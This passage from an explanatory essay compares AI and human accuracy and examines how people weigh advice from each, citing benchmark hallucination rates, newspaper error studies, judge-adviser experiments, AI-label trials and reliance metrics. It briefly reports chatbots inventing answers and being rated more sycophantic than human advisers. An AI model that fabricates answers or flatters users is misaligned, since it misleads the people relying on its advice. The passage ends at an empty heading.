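| Wrong answers | 0.59 × 30 = 17.7 | 0.04 × 30 = 1.2 |
| Questions declined | 12.3 | 28.8 |
| Answers given | 87.7 | 71.2 |
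| Share of given answers that are wrong | 17.7 ÷ 87.7 ≈ 20% | 1.2 ÷ 71.2 ≈ 1.7% |

Both models have an accuracy of 70%, but a user should expect an answer from the first to be right about 80% of the time and one from the second about 98% of the time. The last row, the share of given answers that are wrong, is the one that matters for deciding whether to believe an answer. It equals *h*(1 − *a*) ÷ (*a* + *h*(1 − *a*)), where *a* is the accuracy and *h* the hallucination rate. A model with the same 59% hallucination rate but an accuracy of 90% would be wrong in only about 6% of the answers it gave.

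Real figures make the choice between models less obvious. Argon answers 48% of the test's questions correctly. Since 4% of its definite answers are wrong, it gets about 2% of all the questions wrong and leaves the other half unanswered or only partly answered. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% correctly and has a net score (percentage correct minus percentage incorrect) of 67, so it gets about 12% wrong. That means about 13% of its definite answers are wrong, but it also gives 31 more right answers per 100 questions than Argon. If one wrong answer cancels out *k* right ones, Fable is worth 79 − 12*k* and Argon 48 − 2*k*, so Argon is the better adviser when *k* is above about 3.

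A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, and the small model LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest rates on the test, at 8%.

The rate also varies with settings that users may never notice. Gemini 4 Carbon, a sibling of Argon, has a rate of 11% with high reasoning effort and 4% with medium. The choice of questions may matter even more. Argon's rate was 15% at the end of September (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026) and 4% a month later. In between, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the questions that had become too easy or were public, and rewrote ambiguous ones. GPT-6 Astra's rate barely changed with the new questions, from 51% to 50%. Perhaps the new questions suit Argon, or perhaps Google altered the model.

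Other tests use "hallucination rate" to mean something else. Fortune (2026) reported that on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it changed the model's hallucination rate in its announcement from 4.2% to 2%. That figure came from a different measure than the 51%, and a user who had seen only OpenAI's number would have formed a very different impression from one who had seen only the 51%.

### Errors in newspapers

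The usual way to measure human journalists' accuracy is to send published stories to the people quoted in them and ask what is wrong. Scott Maier did this in *Accuracy Matters* (2005) with about 4,800 people whom 14 American newspapers had used as sources. They found errors in 61% of the local news and feature stories. Some were factual, such as a wrong name or date, and others were matters of judgment, such as a quotation out of context or an exaggerated claim.

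Colin Porlezza, Maier and Stephan Russ-Mohl later used the same method in Europe. In *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (2012), they report factual errors in 60% of Swiss stories and 52% of Italian ones, compared with 48% in the United States.

The EBU's journalists also found some factual inaccuracy, minor or significant, in 48% of chatbot answers. The matching figures don't show that chatbots and American newspapers are equally accurate, because the checkers and the topics were different. A person quoted in a story knows facts about it that no outside checker could find, but may also count an unflattering description as an error. The journalists in the EBU study had no such personal knowledge or stake. The newspaper stories were mostly local, while the chatbot questions were about major world events that thousands of reporters had covered.

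Length distorts the comparison as well. Suppose, for illustration, that a newspaper and a chatbot each get 97% of their claims right, and that errors occur independently. A newspaper story with 30 claims then has a 60% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.97³⁰), and a chatbot answer with five claims has a 14% chance (1 − 0.97⁵). The newspaper looks about four times worse by this measure, even though each of its claims is just as likely to be right. Researchers comparing humans with machines therefore need to count errors per claim or use texts of similar length.

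The EBU concedes that all media organizations make occasional errors, but argues that they have robust processes for correcting them. But Maier's *Setting the Record Straight* (2007) found that American newspapers had corrected fewer than 2% of the stories in which sources had identified factual errors. Many sources never tell the newspaper about an error, so editors cannot correct it. Public broadcasters may do better today than American newspapers did two decades ago, but a reader who judges a newspaper by its corrections column will greatly overestimate its accuracy.

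In Maier's 2005 study, sources rated a newspaper as less credible when they had found more errors, or more serious ones. Ordinary readers can seldom spot such errors, except when a story is about their own workplace or street.

### A percentage of people and a percentage of answers

The EBU's foreword compares the study's results with a BBC survey in which just over a third of British adults said they completely trust AI to produce accurate summaries of information, and it calls this confidence misplaced. That is fair for anyone who meant "completely" literally, since every assistant in the study made errors. But the comparison doesn't show whether the other two thirds expected too much, too little or the right amount.

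The share of people who trust a source need not match the source's accuracy, even when everyone judges that accuracy correctly. Imagine 100 people who all correctly believe that a chatbot gets 80% of answers right. Thirty-five of them would say they trust anything that is right at least 75% of the time, and the other 65 would require at least 95%. In a survey, 35% would say they trust the chatbot, which looks like serious undertrust next to its 80% accuracy, although all 100 people are perfectly calibrated. If the chatbot improved to 90% and everyone noticed, the survey result would still be 35%.

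The Reuters Institute's 2026 survey has the same problem. In it, 37% of respondents trust most news and 20% trust news from chatbots, but neither figure shows how often people expect those sources to be wrong. The gap does suggest that people think less of chatbots than of other news sources, provided they judge both by the same standard. But they may forgive a newspaper for mistakes that they would hold against a chatbot.

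People's approval of how news is *selected* can't be checked against an error rate, because even a front page full of celebrity gossip can be accurate in every word. But researchers could measure parts of what people want from selection, such as how many of a feed's stories later needed correcting or how many different outlets it drew on. They could then ask people to estimate those numbers and check whether the estimates are right.

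### A model alone and a person using it

Even a well-measured error rate may not reflect how a model performs in ordinary use, because most tests give the model complete, clearly worded questions. Real users leave out details, ask follow-up questions and misread the replies. Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne and colleagues showed how much this matters in a medical experiment, reported in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025).

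Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios from a set of ten that doctors had written. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and say what the person should do, on a five-step scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

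When tested on the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants working with the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. On both measures they did no better than the control group.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of the conversations, well below their score when tested alone, partly because participants had described the symptoms incompletely. Participants also often left the right suggestion out of their final answer, usually after the model had offered several. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people deal with false answers from chatbots, cites the experiment as a sign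 that the gap can come from the interaction and not only from errors in the model.

So a patient who expects a chatbot to identify the problem 95% of the time is calibrated to how it performs when given a full description, which isn't how patients use it. Expecting 35% is realistic for a patient using the chatbot, but underestimates what it could do with a full description. A researcher who compared either patient's trust with the wrong figure would misjudge whether it was calibrated. All three models date from 2024, and current ones may ask better follow-up questions, which would narrow the gap between the two figures. Only a new experiment with human participants could show by how much.

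### What a survey would have to ask

To produce answers that can be set against an error rate, a survey would have to ask for an estimate in the same unit. Instead of "Do you trust ChatGPT?", it could show respondents ten typical questions and ask:

- How many of these would the free version of ChatGPT try to answer?
- How many of the answers it gave would contain a mistake that could seriously mislead you?

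Researchers would then put the same questions to the same version and have the answers marked by the standard in the second question. Asking about attempts separately matters because two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how often the answers they give are wrong, as in the 20% and 1.7% example. To learn whether people expect the right results from *using* the chatbot, the researchers would also need other people to try the task with it, as Bean and colleagues did.

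Respondents who have never used the product could be allowed to say that they have no idea, since forcing them to give a number would mix guesses with opinions. An average estimate would still hide individual mistakes. If half the sample expected two errors in ten and the other half expected eight, the average would be correct for a chatbot that makes five. Researchers would have to compare each person's estimate with the measured rate, as methods for scoring people's confidence do answer by answer.

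Opinions about chatbots also need to be compared with errors from the same period. The EBU collected its chatbot answers in May and June 2025, and YouGov carried out the Reuters Institute's six-country survey in June and July, an unusually close match. But by the time the EBU published its findings that October, the free version of ChatGPT had moved from GPT-4o to a version of GPT-5.

Models now change even faster. In September 2026 OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days. That month Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate had dropped from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its test, even the best models gave only slightly more correct answers than incorrect ones. A year later Fable's net score was 67 on a version that no longer included the easiest questions. An annual survey about "ChatGPT" covers several models with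 very different error rates.

Running the survey and the test in the same week would solve only part of this problem. People form their opinion of a chatbot over months of use, or from a story they read about a chatbot inventing a court case, and may not notice when the company replaces the model. Someone who expects frequent errors in December may have judged the previous spring's model quite accurately. To separate outdated trust from careless trust, researchers would need to know which versions each person had used and when, and to test those versions before the company withdrew them.

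## The same advice under a different name

A person who trusts a doctor more than a chatbot may have noticed that the doctor gives better answers, or may simply prefer doctors. To separate the two, researchers can give everyone the same answer but tell some people it comes from a person and others it comes from a machine. Any difference in how the two groups treat the answer must come from what they were told about its source.

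### First estimate, advice, revised estimate

Many of these experiments use a procedure called the judge-adviser system. A participant, the judge, first estimates something alone, such as the weight of a man in a photograph. The judge then sees another estimate of the same thing, which serves as advice, and makes a revised estimate. Researchers often pay participants for accuracy to give them a reason to use the advice well.

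The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses 143 pounds, sees advice of 163 and changes the guess to 152. They have moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, so the weight they gave it is 0.45. The weight is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely.

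The formula can give extreme weights when the first estimate is close to the advice. Someone who goes from 162 to 165 pounds after seeing advice of 163 gets a weight of 3. If the first guess was exactly 163, the weight is undefined because the formula would divide by zero. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) counted every weight above 1 as 1 and every weight below 0 as 0.

Without a first estimate, researchers couldn't tell a person who followed the advice from one who already agreed with it. Of the 22 experiments on AI advice that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a multi-step procedure like this one, and 4 showed the advice along with the question (at least two did both). But asking for a first estimate may also change what people do, because someone who has just committed to a number may be less willing to follow the advice than someone who asks a chatbot without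 guessing first.

### How much weight advice deserves

Suppose that a person's estimates are right on average, with errors that have a standard deviation of σₚ, and that the adviser's are also right on average, with a standard deviation of σₐ. Suppose too that the two sets of errors are independent. If the person puts a weight of *w* on the advice, the revised estimate is (1 − *w*) times their own estimate plus *w* times the advice. The variance of its error is

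(1 − *w*)²σₚ² + *w*²σₐ²

This is smallest where its derivative with respect to *w* is zero, which gives

best *w* = σₚ² ÷ (σₚ² + σₐ²)

The best weight for the advice is the person's own error variance divided by the sum of that variance and the adviser's. If the person's standard deviation is 10 pounds and the adviser's is 5, the weight is 100 ÷ 125 = 0.8. If both are 5, the weight is 25 ÷ 50 = 0.5. A poor judge should give the same advice more weight than a good judge should. The table gives the standard deviation of the revised estimate's error, in pounds, for an adviser with a standard deviation of 5.

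| Weight of advice | Person's own standard deviation is 10 | Person's own standard deviation is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.3 | 7.2 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

A person who is as good as the adviser gains nothing by adopting the advice completely, because that discards their own equally informative estimate. The poor judge in the middle column does better by adopting the advice completely than by moving halfway toward it, but does best by giving their own estimate a weight of one fifth.

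A person's errors are often correlated with a chatbot's, for example when the person has read the same article that the chatbot draws on. If the correlation is ρ, the best weight to put on the chatbot's advice is (σₚ² − ρσₚσₐ) ÷ (σₚ² + σₐ² − 2ρσₚσₐ), where σₚ and σₐ are the standard deviations of the person's and the chatbot's errors. With standard deviations of 10 and 5 and a correlation of 0.5, the weight is 1, so the person should drop their own estimate entirely.

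The formula also shows why people can reasonably treat identical advice differently. Suppose someone has a standard deviation of 10 and believes an algorithm's is 5 and another participant's is 10. They should give the same number a weight of 0.8 if they think it comes from the algorithm and 0.5 if they think it comes from the participant. To show that a preference for either source is an error, a researcher has to show that the person's beliefs about the sources are wrong, or that the weights don't follow from those beliefs.

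### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of how people choose between a human forecaster and a statistical model. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers and forecast how well real students had done compared with their classmates. Some participants made 15 practice forecasts and saw the right answers, some saw the model's forecasts and the right answers, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on their own forecasts or the model's for 10 more students.

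The model missed by 22 percentile points on average and the participants by 27. In another task, ranking American states by number of airline passengers, the model missed by about 4 ranks and participants by more than 8. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. They also had less confidence in it, by about half a point on a five-point scale in the first study. Seeing a human's mistakes lowered confidence in the human in only one of the four studies that tested this.

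Losing confidence in a model after watching it miss by 22 percentile points can be reasonable, since people may have expected it to do better. Fifteen forecasts are also a small sample, and 29 of the 90 people who saw both forecasters in the first study did not see the model do better. But across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both did. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen its results, although in one study the difference could have been due to chance. Rejecting the model was a mistake that cost them money, because they were paid for accuracy and the model was more accurate.

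Participants also had to bet on one forecaster or the other, although combining the two forecasts might have been best. If we use the average misses in place of standard deviations and assume the errors were unbiased and independent, the best weight on the model would have been about 0.6 for the student forecasts and 0.8 for the airline passenger forecasts.

Logg and colleagues tested what happens when only the name changes, which Dietvorst and colleagues did not do because their model and humans made different forecasts. In three of Logg and colleagues' experiments, everyone saw the same number, the average of many earlier participants' estimates. Half read that it came from other people and half that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm simply took the average.

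| Task | Participants | Weight when credited to people | Weight when credited to an algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Forecasting a song's place in the charts | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predicting how attractive someone would find a date | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

Logg and colleagues call this preference algorithm appreciation. When they asked 119 specialist researchers to predict the results of the dating task, the researchers expected the opposite: that participants would give 0.14 more weight to advice from people than to advice from the algorithm.

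People varied a lot around these averages. A mean of 0.45 could come from everyone moving 45% of the way toward the advice, which would give a standard deviation of 0, or from 45% of people adopting the advice fully and the rest ignoring it, which would give 0.50. In the photograph task the standard deviation was 0.37, so some people moved much further than others.

The findings of aversion and appreciation are compatible, because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make any mistakes. Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst's participants who had not seen any performance either preferred the model or were indifferent. Some apparent aversion to algorithms is attachment to one's own opinion. In another experiment, 88% of people bet on an algorithm over another participant, but only 66% bet on it over themselves.

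#### Preferring the algorithm and still using it too little

The formula can be used to work out what participants would have had to believe for their weights to be optimal. In the photograph task, a weight of 0.45 would be best for someone who expected the algorithm's errors to be about 11% larger than their own, and a weight of 0.30 for someone who expected errors about 53% larger. The advice was 163 pounds and the man weighed 164, so people who followed either source more closely would have done better.

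Logg and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the sources really differed. They told some participants that their advice came from one person chosen at random out of 314, and others that it came from an algorithm based on all 314 people's estimates. Another person's estimate is on average as good as one's own, so it should get a weight of about 0.5. An average of 314 unbiased and independent estimates has 1/314 of the variance of a single one, so it should get a weight of nearly 1. Participants gave the single person 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34, a difference of 0.10 when it should have been about 0.50.

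These participants showed algorithm appreciation but underused the algorithm more than they underused the person. A researcher who looked only at which source got more weight would have worried that they trusted machines too much. People may have suspected that all 314 participants shared some bias, such as guessing too low, which would justify a weight below 1. But such a bias would also make the single person's advice less useful.

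When 70 American national security professionals made the same forecasts as members of the public, they discounted advice heavily, and more than the public did, whether Logg and colleagues credited it to people or to an algorithm. This would have been right if their own estimates had been much more accurate, but they were no more accurate than the public when the advice was credited to people, and less accurate when it was credited to an algorithm.

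### When people prefer the machine

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Xin Qin and colleagues, 2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It measured preference with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People preferred AI (*d* = 0.27) for tasks where it seems more capable than humans and nobody needs individual treatment. They preferred humans for all other tasks (*d* = −0.50). If ratings are normally distributed, a *d* of −0.50 means the average rating of a human is higher than about 69% of the ratings of AI.

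People tend to prefer AI for forecasting a product's sales but not for medical decisions, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where one of the researchers works. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives the example of patients who prefer a doctor even when AI is more accurate at finding skin cancer in images, because they feel that their own circumstances matter. That could be reasonable if the doctor also knows the patient's history and the AI sees only a photograph. But if the history adds nothing to the diagnosis, choosing the doctor makes it less accurate.

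The meta-analysis can't show which of these preferences were warranted, because coders rated how capable AI seemed in each context, and AI may be strong at a task where it seems weak. Results also varied within each kind of task. For the kind where people preferred AI on average, the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* estimates, after removing outliers, that 80% of comparable new results would fall between −0.14 and 0.67, so some would show a slight preference for humans.

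Qin and colleagues included no articles published after 2022, so their results describe opinions of robots, hiring software and forecasting models from before most people had used a chatbot. In a second meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal*, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) reviewed two decades of experiments on how consumers respond to AI. They found a mild average aversion (*d* = −0.21) across 440 results. They argue that the aversion depends on context, is changing fast and is often an artifact of how researchers study it.

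### Advice in conversation

Chatbots can give reasons for their advice, unlike systems that only display a number. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maximilian Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people decide on a donation after discussing it with a chatbot or another person, or without any advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also as more sycophantic (more inclined to flatter or agree). But donations did not differ between the three groups.

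The donations give no sign that people now rely on chatbots more than on humans, although the ratings alone would suggest it. This gap fits a pattern in Qin's meta-analysis, where the preference for AI was stronger in attitudes than in behavior. But people with a human adviser gave about as much as people with no adviser, so the advice may have had little influence, whoever gave it. There is also no correct amount to give to charity, so the donations can't show whose advice people should have followed.

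The higher ratings may not come from the name "AI" either. In the chat logs, the chatbots shared more facts and more often stated their opinion and justified their recommendations. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), which compares chatbots and humans who have built up a track record, the chatbots' messages were about four times as long as the humans'. To isolate the effect of the name in a conversation, researchers would have to let everyone talk to the same chatbot and tell half of them that it was a person.

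### Labels on headlines

Written text is easier to hold fixed. The most useful experiments change the label and also include both true and false items, because this shows whether a label makes people better at telling them apart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people believe 70% of true headlines and 40% of false ones when there is no label. An "AI-generated" label could change this in several ways:

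| | True headlines believed | False headlines believed | Difference | Correct judgments, if half are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 65% |
| Label: equal fall | 60% | 30% | 30 points | 65% |
| Label: larger fall for false headlines | 68% | 20% | 48 points | 74% |
| Label: larger fall for true headlines | 55% | 38% | 17 points | 58.5% |

If belief in true and false headlines falls equally, people are applying a general discount and are no better at telling the two apart. They get better at it if belief falls more for false headlines, and worse if it falls more for true ones. If the experiment included only false headlines, all three labels would look helpful, because each reduces belief in them.

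Comparing percentages works badly near the ends of the scale. If nearly everyone already disbelieves a false headline, a label can barely lower belief in it further, even if the label makes people doubt everything. Signal detection theory's measure of discrimination, d′, handles this better.

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports an experiment of this type with nearly 2,000 Americans. Each saw 16 headlines, half true and half false. Journalists or other people wrote half of each kind, and ChatGPT wrote the rest from the full articles. Some of the human-written headlines were also labeled as AI-generated, so the effect of the label could be separated from that of the writing.

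Without any labels, people rated true headlines 1.32 points higher than false ones on a six-point accuracy scale, and ChatGPT's versions 0.23 points higher than the human ones. Labeling ChatGPT's headlines lowered their perceived accuracy by 0.21 points, nearly canceling that advantage. The label lowered ratings generally, by about the same amount whether headlines were true or false and whether ChatGPT or humans had written them.

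The AI label lowered ratings only slightly. A label reading "false" lowered them about three times as much, so people did not take "AI-generated" to mean "false". The AI label also had no measurable effect on general trust in news or on belief in unlabeled headlines.

Earlier and later experiments mostly agree. In two experiments with 4,034 Americans, Longoni, Pennycook and colleagues (2022) found that people were more likely to reject a headline they thought AI had written, whether it was true or false. Many such studies use volunteers from online panels, who may differ from the public. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a probability sample of British adults, and showed half of them a text with an AI label and half the same text without one. The label lowered perceived accuracy but had limited other effects. However, some earlier experiments it reviews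 found no significant effect on credibility or quality.

#### Labels on images

An AI label on an image can also mislead, because the origin of an image doesn't show whether the story it accompanies is true. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) tested AI labels on posts that combined an image with a true or false claim. One group saw correct labels. The other saw some AI-generated images without labels and some human-made images wrongly labeled as AI-generated.

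For posts with AI-generated images, people who saw the correct labels were better at judging false claims than the other group, but worse at judging true ones. They seem to have taken the label to mean that the claim was false, although it described only the image. A company that tested its labels only on false claims would have seen only the improvement.

### Labels on medical answers

With medical advice, rejecting a good answer can do as much harm as accepting a bad one. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (*NEJM AI*, 2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested how the public judges answers from doctors and from GPT-3, a 2020 language model. The questions came from an online health service where doctors had already answered them. Four doctors rated the AI answers for accuracy, and the researchers picked 30 with high scores and 30 with low scores,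 along with 30 answers from the service's doctors.

In one experiment people judged the answers without knowing who had written them:

| Answers | Called valid | Average trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 |
| Doctors | 81% | 3.85 |

People called 87% of the low-accuracy answers valid, only 8 percentage points less than for the high-accuracy ones. In a separate experiment, they guessed whether a doctor or AI had written each answer and were right about half the time. So these ratings didn't reflect a general distrust of AI, because people couldn't tell which answers came from AI.

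Shekar and colleagues then gave another 100 people the same kinds of answers under a randomly assigned label: "Doctor", "AI" or "Doctor assisted by A.I." The labels had little effect on most ratings. But people trusted high-accuracy AI answers more when they were labeled "Doctor" than when they were labeled "AI". The label didn't significantly affect trust in low-accuracy AI answers. If that difference is real, the AI label made people worse at telling good answers from bad, as in the last row of the headline example.

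The evidence for this is thin. Only about 33 people saw each of the three labels. Finding a significant effect for good answers but not for bad ones doesn't establish that the two effects differ, which would take a direct test. The researchers also compared several ratings and found label effects on few of them, so this result needs to be repeated with more people.

#### Professionals and the label

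Doctors may judge AI answers more harshly than the public does. Shekar and colleagues had one group of doctors rate answers written by AI and by doctors while knowing the source, and another group rate them without knowing it. The group that knew rated the AI answers less accurate and less complete, while the other group's ratings showed no significant difference. But the groups were small and made up of different doctors, so some of the gap may come from one group grading more strictly.

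This also affects the study's main result, because the doctors who sorted the AI answers into high and low accuracy knew that AI had written them. If knowing this made the doctors harsher, some answers in the low group may have been better than their scores, and the public's trust in those answers may have been less misplaced than it seems.

A Dutch experiment that Altay and Gilardi describe offers similar evidence. Journalists rated articles more favorably when they were labeled as written by a human, while other participants tended to prefer articles labeled as written by a computer. Professionals may know more about what machines get wrong, or may not want to be replaced by them. Dietvorst and colleagues suspected something similar when they noticed that people bet on the model over another participant more often than over themselves.

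### When a label is a fair clue

An experimenter can make labeled and unlabeled headlines equally likely to be true, but on a real news feed they may not be. If AI-written headlines are wrong more often, readers are right to believe them less. Critics can therefore object that general skepticism is good judgment and looks like prejudice only because the experimenter has removed the reason for it.

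Suppose 90% of the unlabeled headlines in someone's feed are true, and 70% of the labeled ones. A reader who knows only these rates should be 90% sure of an unlabeled headline and 70% sure of a labeled one. That 20-point drop should apply to every labeled headline, including the true ones, because the label doesn't show which ones are false. A well-informed reader's confidence would therefore fall equally for true and false headlines, as a prejudiced reader's would.

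Whether a discount helps also depends on the share of headlines that are true. In the earlier example, the equal fall left correct judgments at 65% because half the headlines were true. If 90% were true, the same fall would reduce correct judgments from 69% to 61%. If 10% were true, it would raise them from 61% to 69%. An experiment with equal numbers of true and false headlines can show that the label doesn't improve discrimination, but it can't show whether the discount would help or harm someone reading the news.

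Researchers could test the objection by collecting labeled and unlabeled articles from the same websites that people ordinarily read. Fact-checkers would check the articles without seeing the labels, and readers would estimate how many of each kind contain a serious error. If labeled articles contain serious errors 5 percentage points more often and readers expect a difference of 30 points, the label does indicate lower reliability, but readers greatly overestimate the difference.

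Another way is to change what the label tells people about how the text was made. In a second experiment with about 3,000 Americans and Britons, Altay and Gilardi told some participants what the label meant. When they said that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, the label lowered ratings about as much as it did without an explanation. When they said that AI had only polished a journalist's text, or had written a first draft from a journalist's sources, the label had no significant effect. Without an explanation, people had apparently assumed that "AI-generated" meant no human involvement.

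The discount disappeared even though the headlines kept their label, which is evidence against a blanket dislike of the word "AI". It doesn't show that the discount was accurate. Altay and Gilardi note that major news organizations seem to use AI mostly under supervision, so readers who assume full automation will often be wrong about how an article was made. The experiment also didn't measure whether fully automated articles contain more errors, so the discount could be wrong even when readers are right about the automation.

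The most direct test is to tell people how accurate each source is. If they use "algorithm" or "human" only as a clue to accuracy, they should treat the two alike once they know that both are right 80% of the time. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla designed a similar experiment, in which managers get advice from a human or an algorithm, with or without an accuracy rate. They expected a high but imperfect rate to increase reliance on the human and to have a more complicated effect on reliance on the algorithm. One possible reason is that 80% could be better than people expected of a human but worse than they expected of an algorithm they had assumed to be nearly perfect.

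If people still preferred one source after learning the accuracy rates, that preference would need explaining. They may not believe the stated rate, or may think it doesn't apply to their case, like the patients who want a doctor to consider their circumstances. They may also have reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as a manager who has to defend a decision to an auditor and may find it easier to say that a colleague recommended it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could ask people how often they expect each source to be right in the case at hand, and use the answers to calculate how much weight each source should get. If people gave a source more or less weight than that, something other than expected accuracy would be affecting their reliance.

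## Telling right advice from wrong

Researchers can test whether people can tell good advice from bad by keeping the source and its name the same and comparing how people treat its right and wrong answers.

### Sorting the disagreements

The procedure is the same as in the judge-adviser experiments, except that each answer is simply right or wrong. Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed a widely used way of scoring the results in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023). As von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) explain in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, the method uses only the cases where the first answer and the advice disagree and one of them is right. That leaves four outcomes:

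| First answer | Advice | Final answer | What the person did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Accepted right advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Rejected right advice (under-reliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Rejected wrong advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Accepted wrong advice (over-reliance) |

Schemmer and colleagues turn the four counts into two ratios:

- relative AI reliance = right advice accepted ÷ (right advice accepted + right advice rejected)
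- relative self-reliance = wrong advice rejected ÷ (wrong advice rejected + wrong advice accepted)

Suppose someone disagrees with the AI on 30 questions. The AI is right on 20 of them, and the person switches to its answer on 12 of those. The AI is wrong on the other 10, and the person keeps their own answer on 7. Relative AI reliance is 12 ÷ 20 = 0.6, and relative self-reliance is 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7. A perfect judge of advice would score 1 on both. Someone who accepts everything scores 1 and 0, someone who rejects everything scores 0 and 1, and someone who flips a coin scores about 0.5 on each. Neither ratio alone shows whether a person can tell right advice from wrong, because they can get a perfect score on it without looking at the advice.

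When the person and the AI agree from the start, we can't tell whether the person relied on the AI, because they may be keeping their own answer. Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used Schemmer's approach, which leaves these cases out, while another 10 used an older one that counts any wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance. Under the older approach, a person who makes a mistake, sees the AI make the same mistake and changes nothing is counted as over-relying on the AI, although they would have been wrong without it.

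### Discrimination and acceptance bias

The ratios mix together how well a person tells right advice from wrong and how willing they are to accept advice at all. Signal detection theory uses the same counts but measures the two separately. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) applied the theory to people working with automatic classifiers. Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Nadine Schlicker (2024) applied it to telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice.

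The hit rate, *H*, is the share of right advice that a person accepts. The false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of wrong advice that they accept. When a question has only two possible answers, *H* equals relative AI reliance and *F* equals 1 minus relative self-reliance. The formulas are:

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

c = −[z(*H*) + z(*F*)] ÷ 2

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal (bell-shaped) curve. Half of the curve lies below its mean, so z(0.50) = 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(0.84) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(0.16) is about −1.

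The formulas come from a theory in which each piece of advice gives a person some impression of how plausible it is. Impressions vary, but right advice seems more plausible on average than wrong advice. The simplest version assumes that the impressions of right advice and of wrong advice each follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the means of the two curves. If d′ is 0, the person can't tell right advice from wrong.

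The person accepts advice whose plausibility to them exceeds a threshold, and c is the position of that threshold, measured from the midpoint between the mean plausibility of right advice and that of wrong advice. These means are d′/2 for right advice and −d′/2 for wrong advice, so z(*H*) = d′/2 − c and z(*F*) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d′. Adding them gives −2c, which is why the formula for c has a minus sign and divides by 2. A positive c means the person tends to reject advice, and a negative c means they tend to accept it.

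The formulas can score the four invented users from the beginning, who each received 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. User B, who accepted half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, has a d′ of 0 and a c of 0. User C, who accepted 60% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, has a d′ of 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53 and a c of 0.51.

User A accepted every answer and user D accepted none. Neither gets a score, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which proposes tests of how well people work with AI, recommends a standard correction that adds one half to each count and one to each total. For A, *H* becomes 80.5 ÷ 81 and *F* becomes 20.5 ÷ 21. But the correction gives A a d′ of 0.52 and D a d′ of −0.52, although neither distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This distortion occurs because there are four times as many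 right answers as wrong ones, so the correction changes *F* more than *H*. It disappears if there are equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

The sign of c can also differ between studies because they define hits and false alarms differently. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a hit is an error that the person catches, and a false alarm is a correct statement that the person changes. Scoring the same behavior this way leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so a reader who overlooks the definition would mistake the most suspicious participants for the most credulous.

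Two groups can differ in c and still have the same accuracy. Suppose both have a d′ of 1 and see equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The cautious group, with a c of 0.5, would accept 50% of the right advice and 16% of the wrong. The trusting group, with a c of −0.5, would accept 84% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong. Both would make the correct decision 67% of the time. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticizes evaluations of AI systems that report only accuracy and how often people agree with the AI, because such evaluations cannot show whether a system has shifted people's threshold.

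### Ten datasets of people and AI advice

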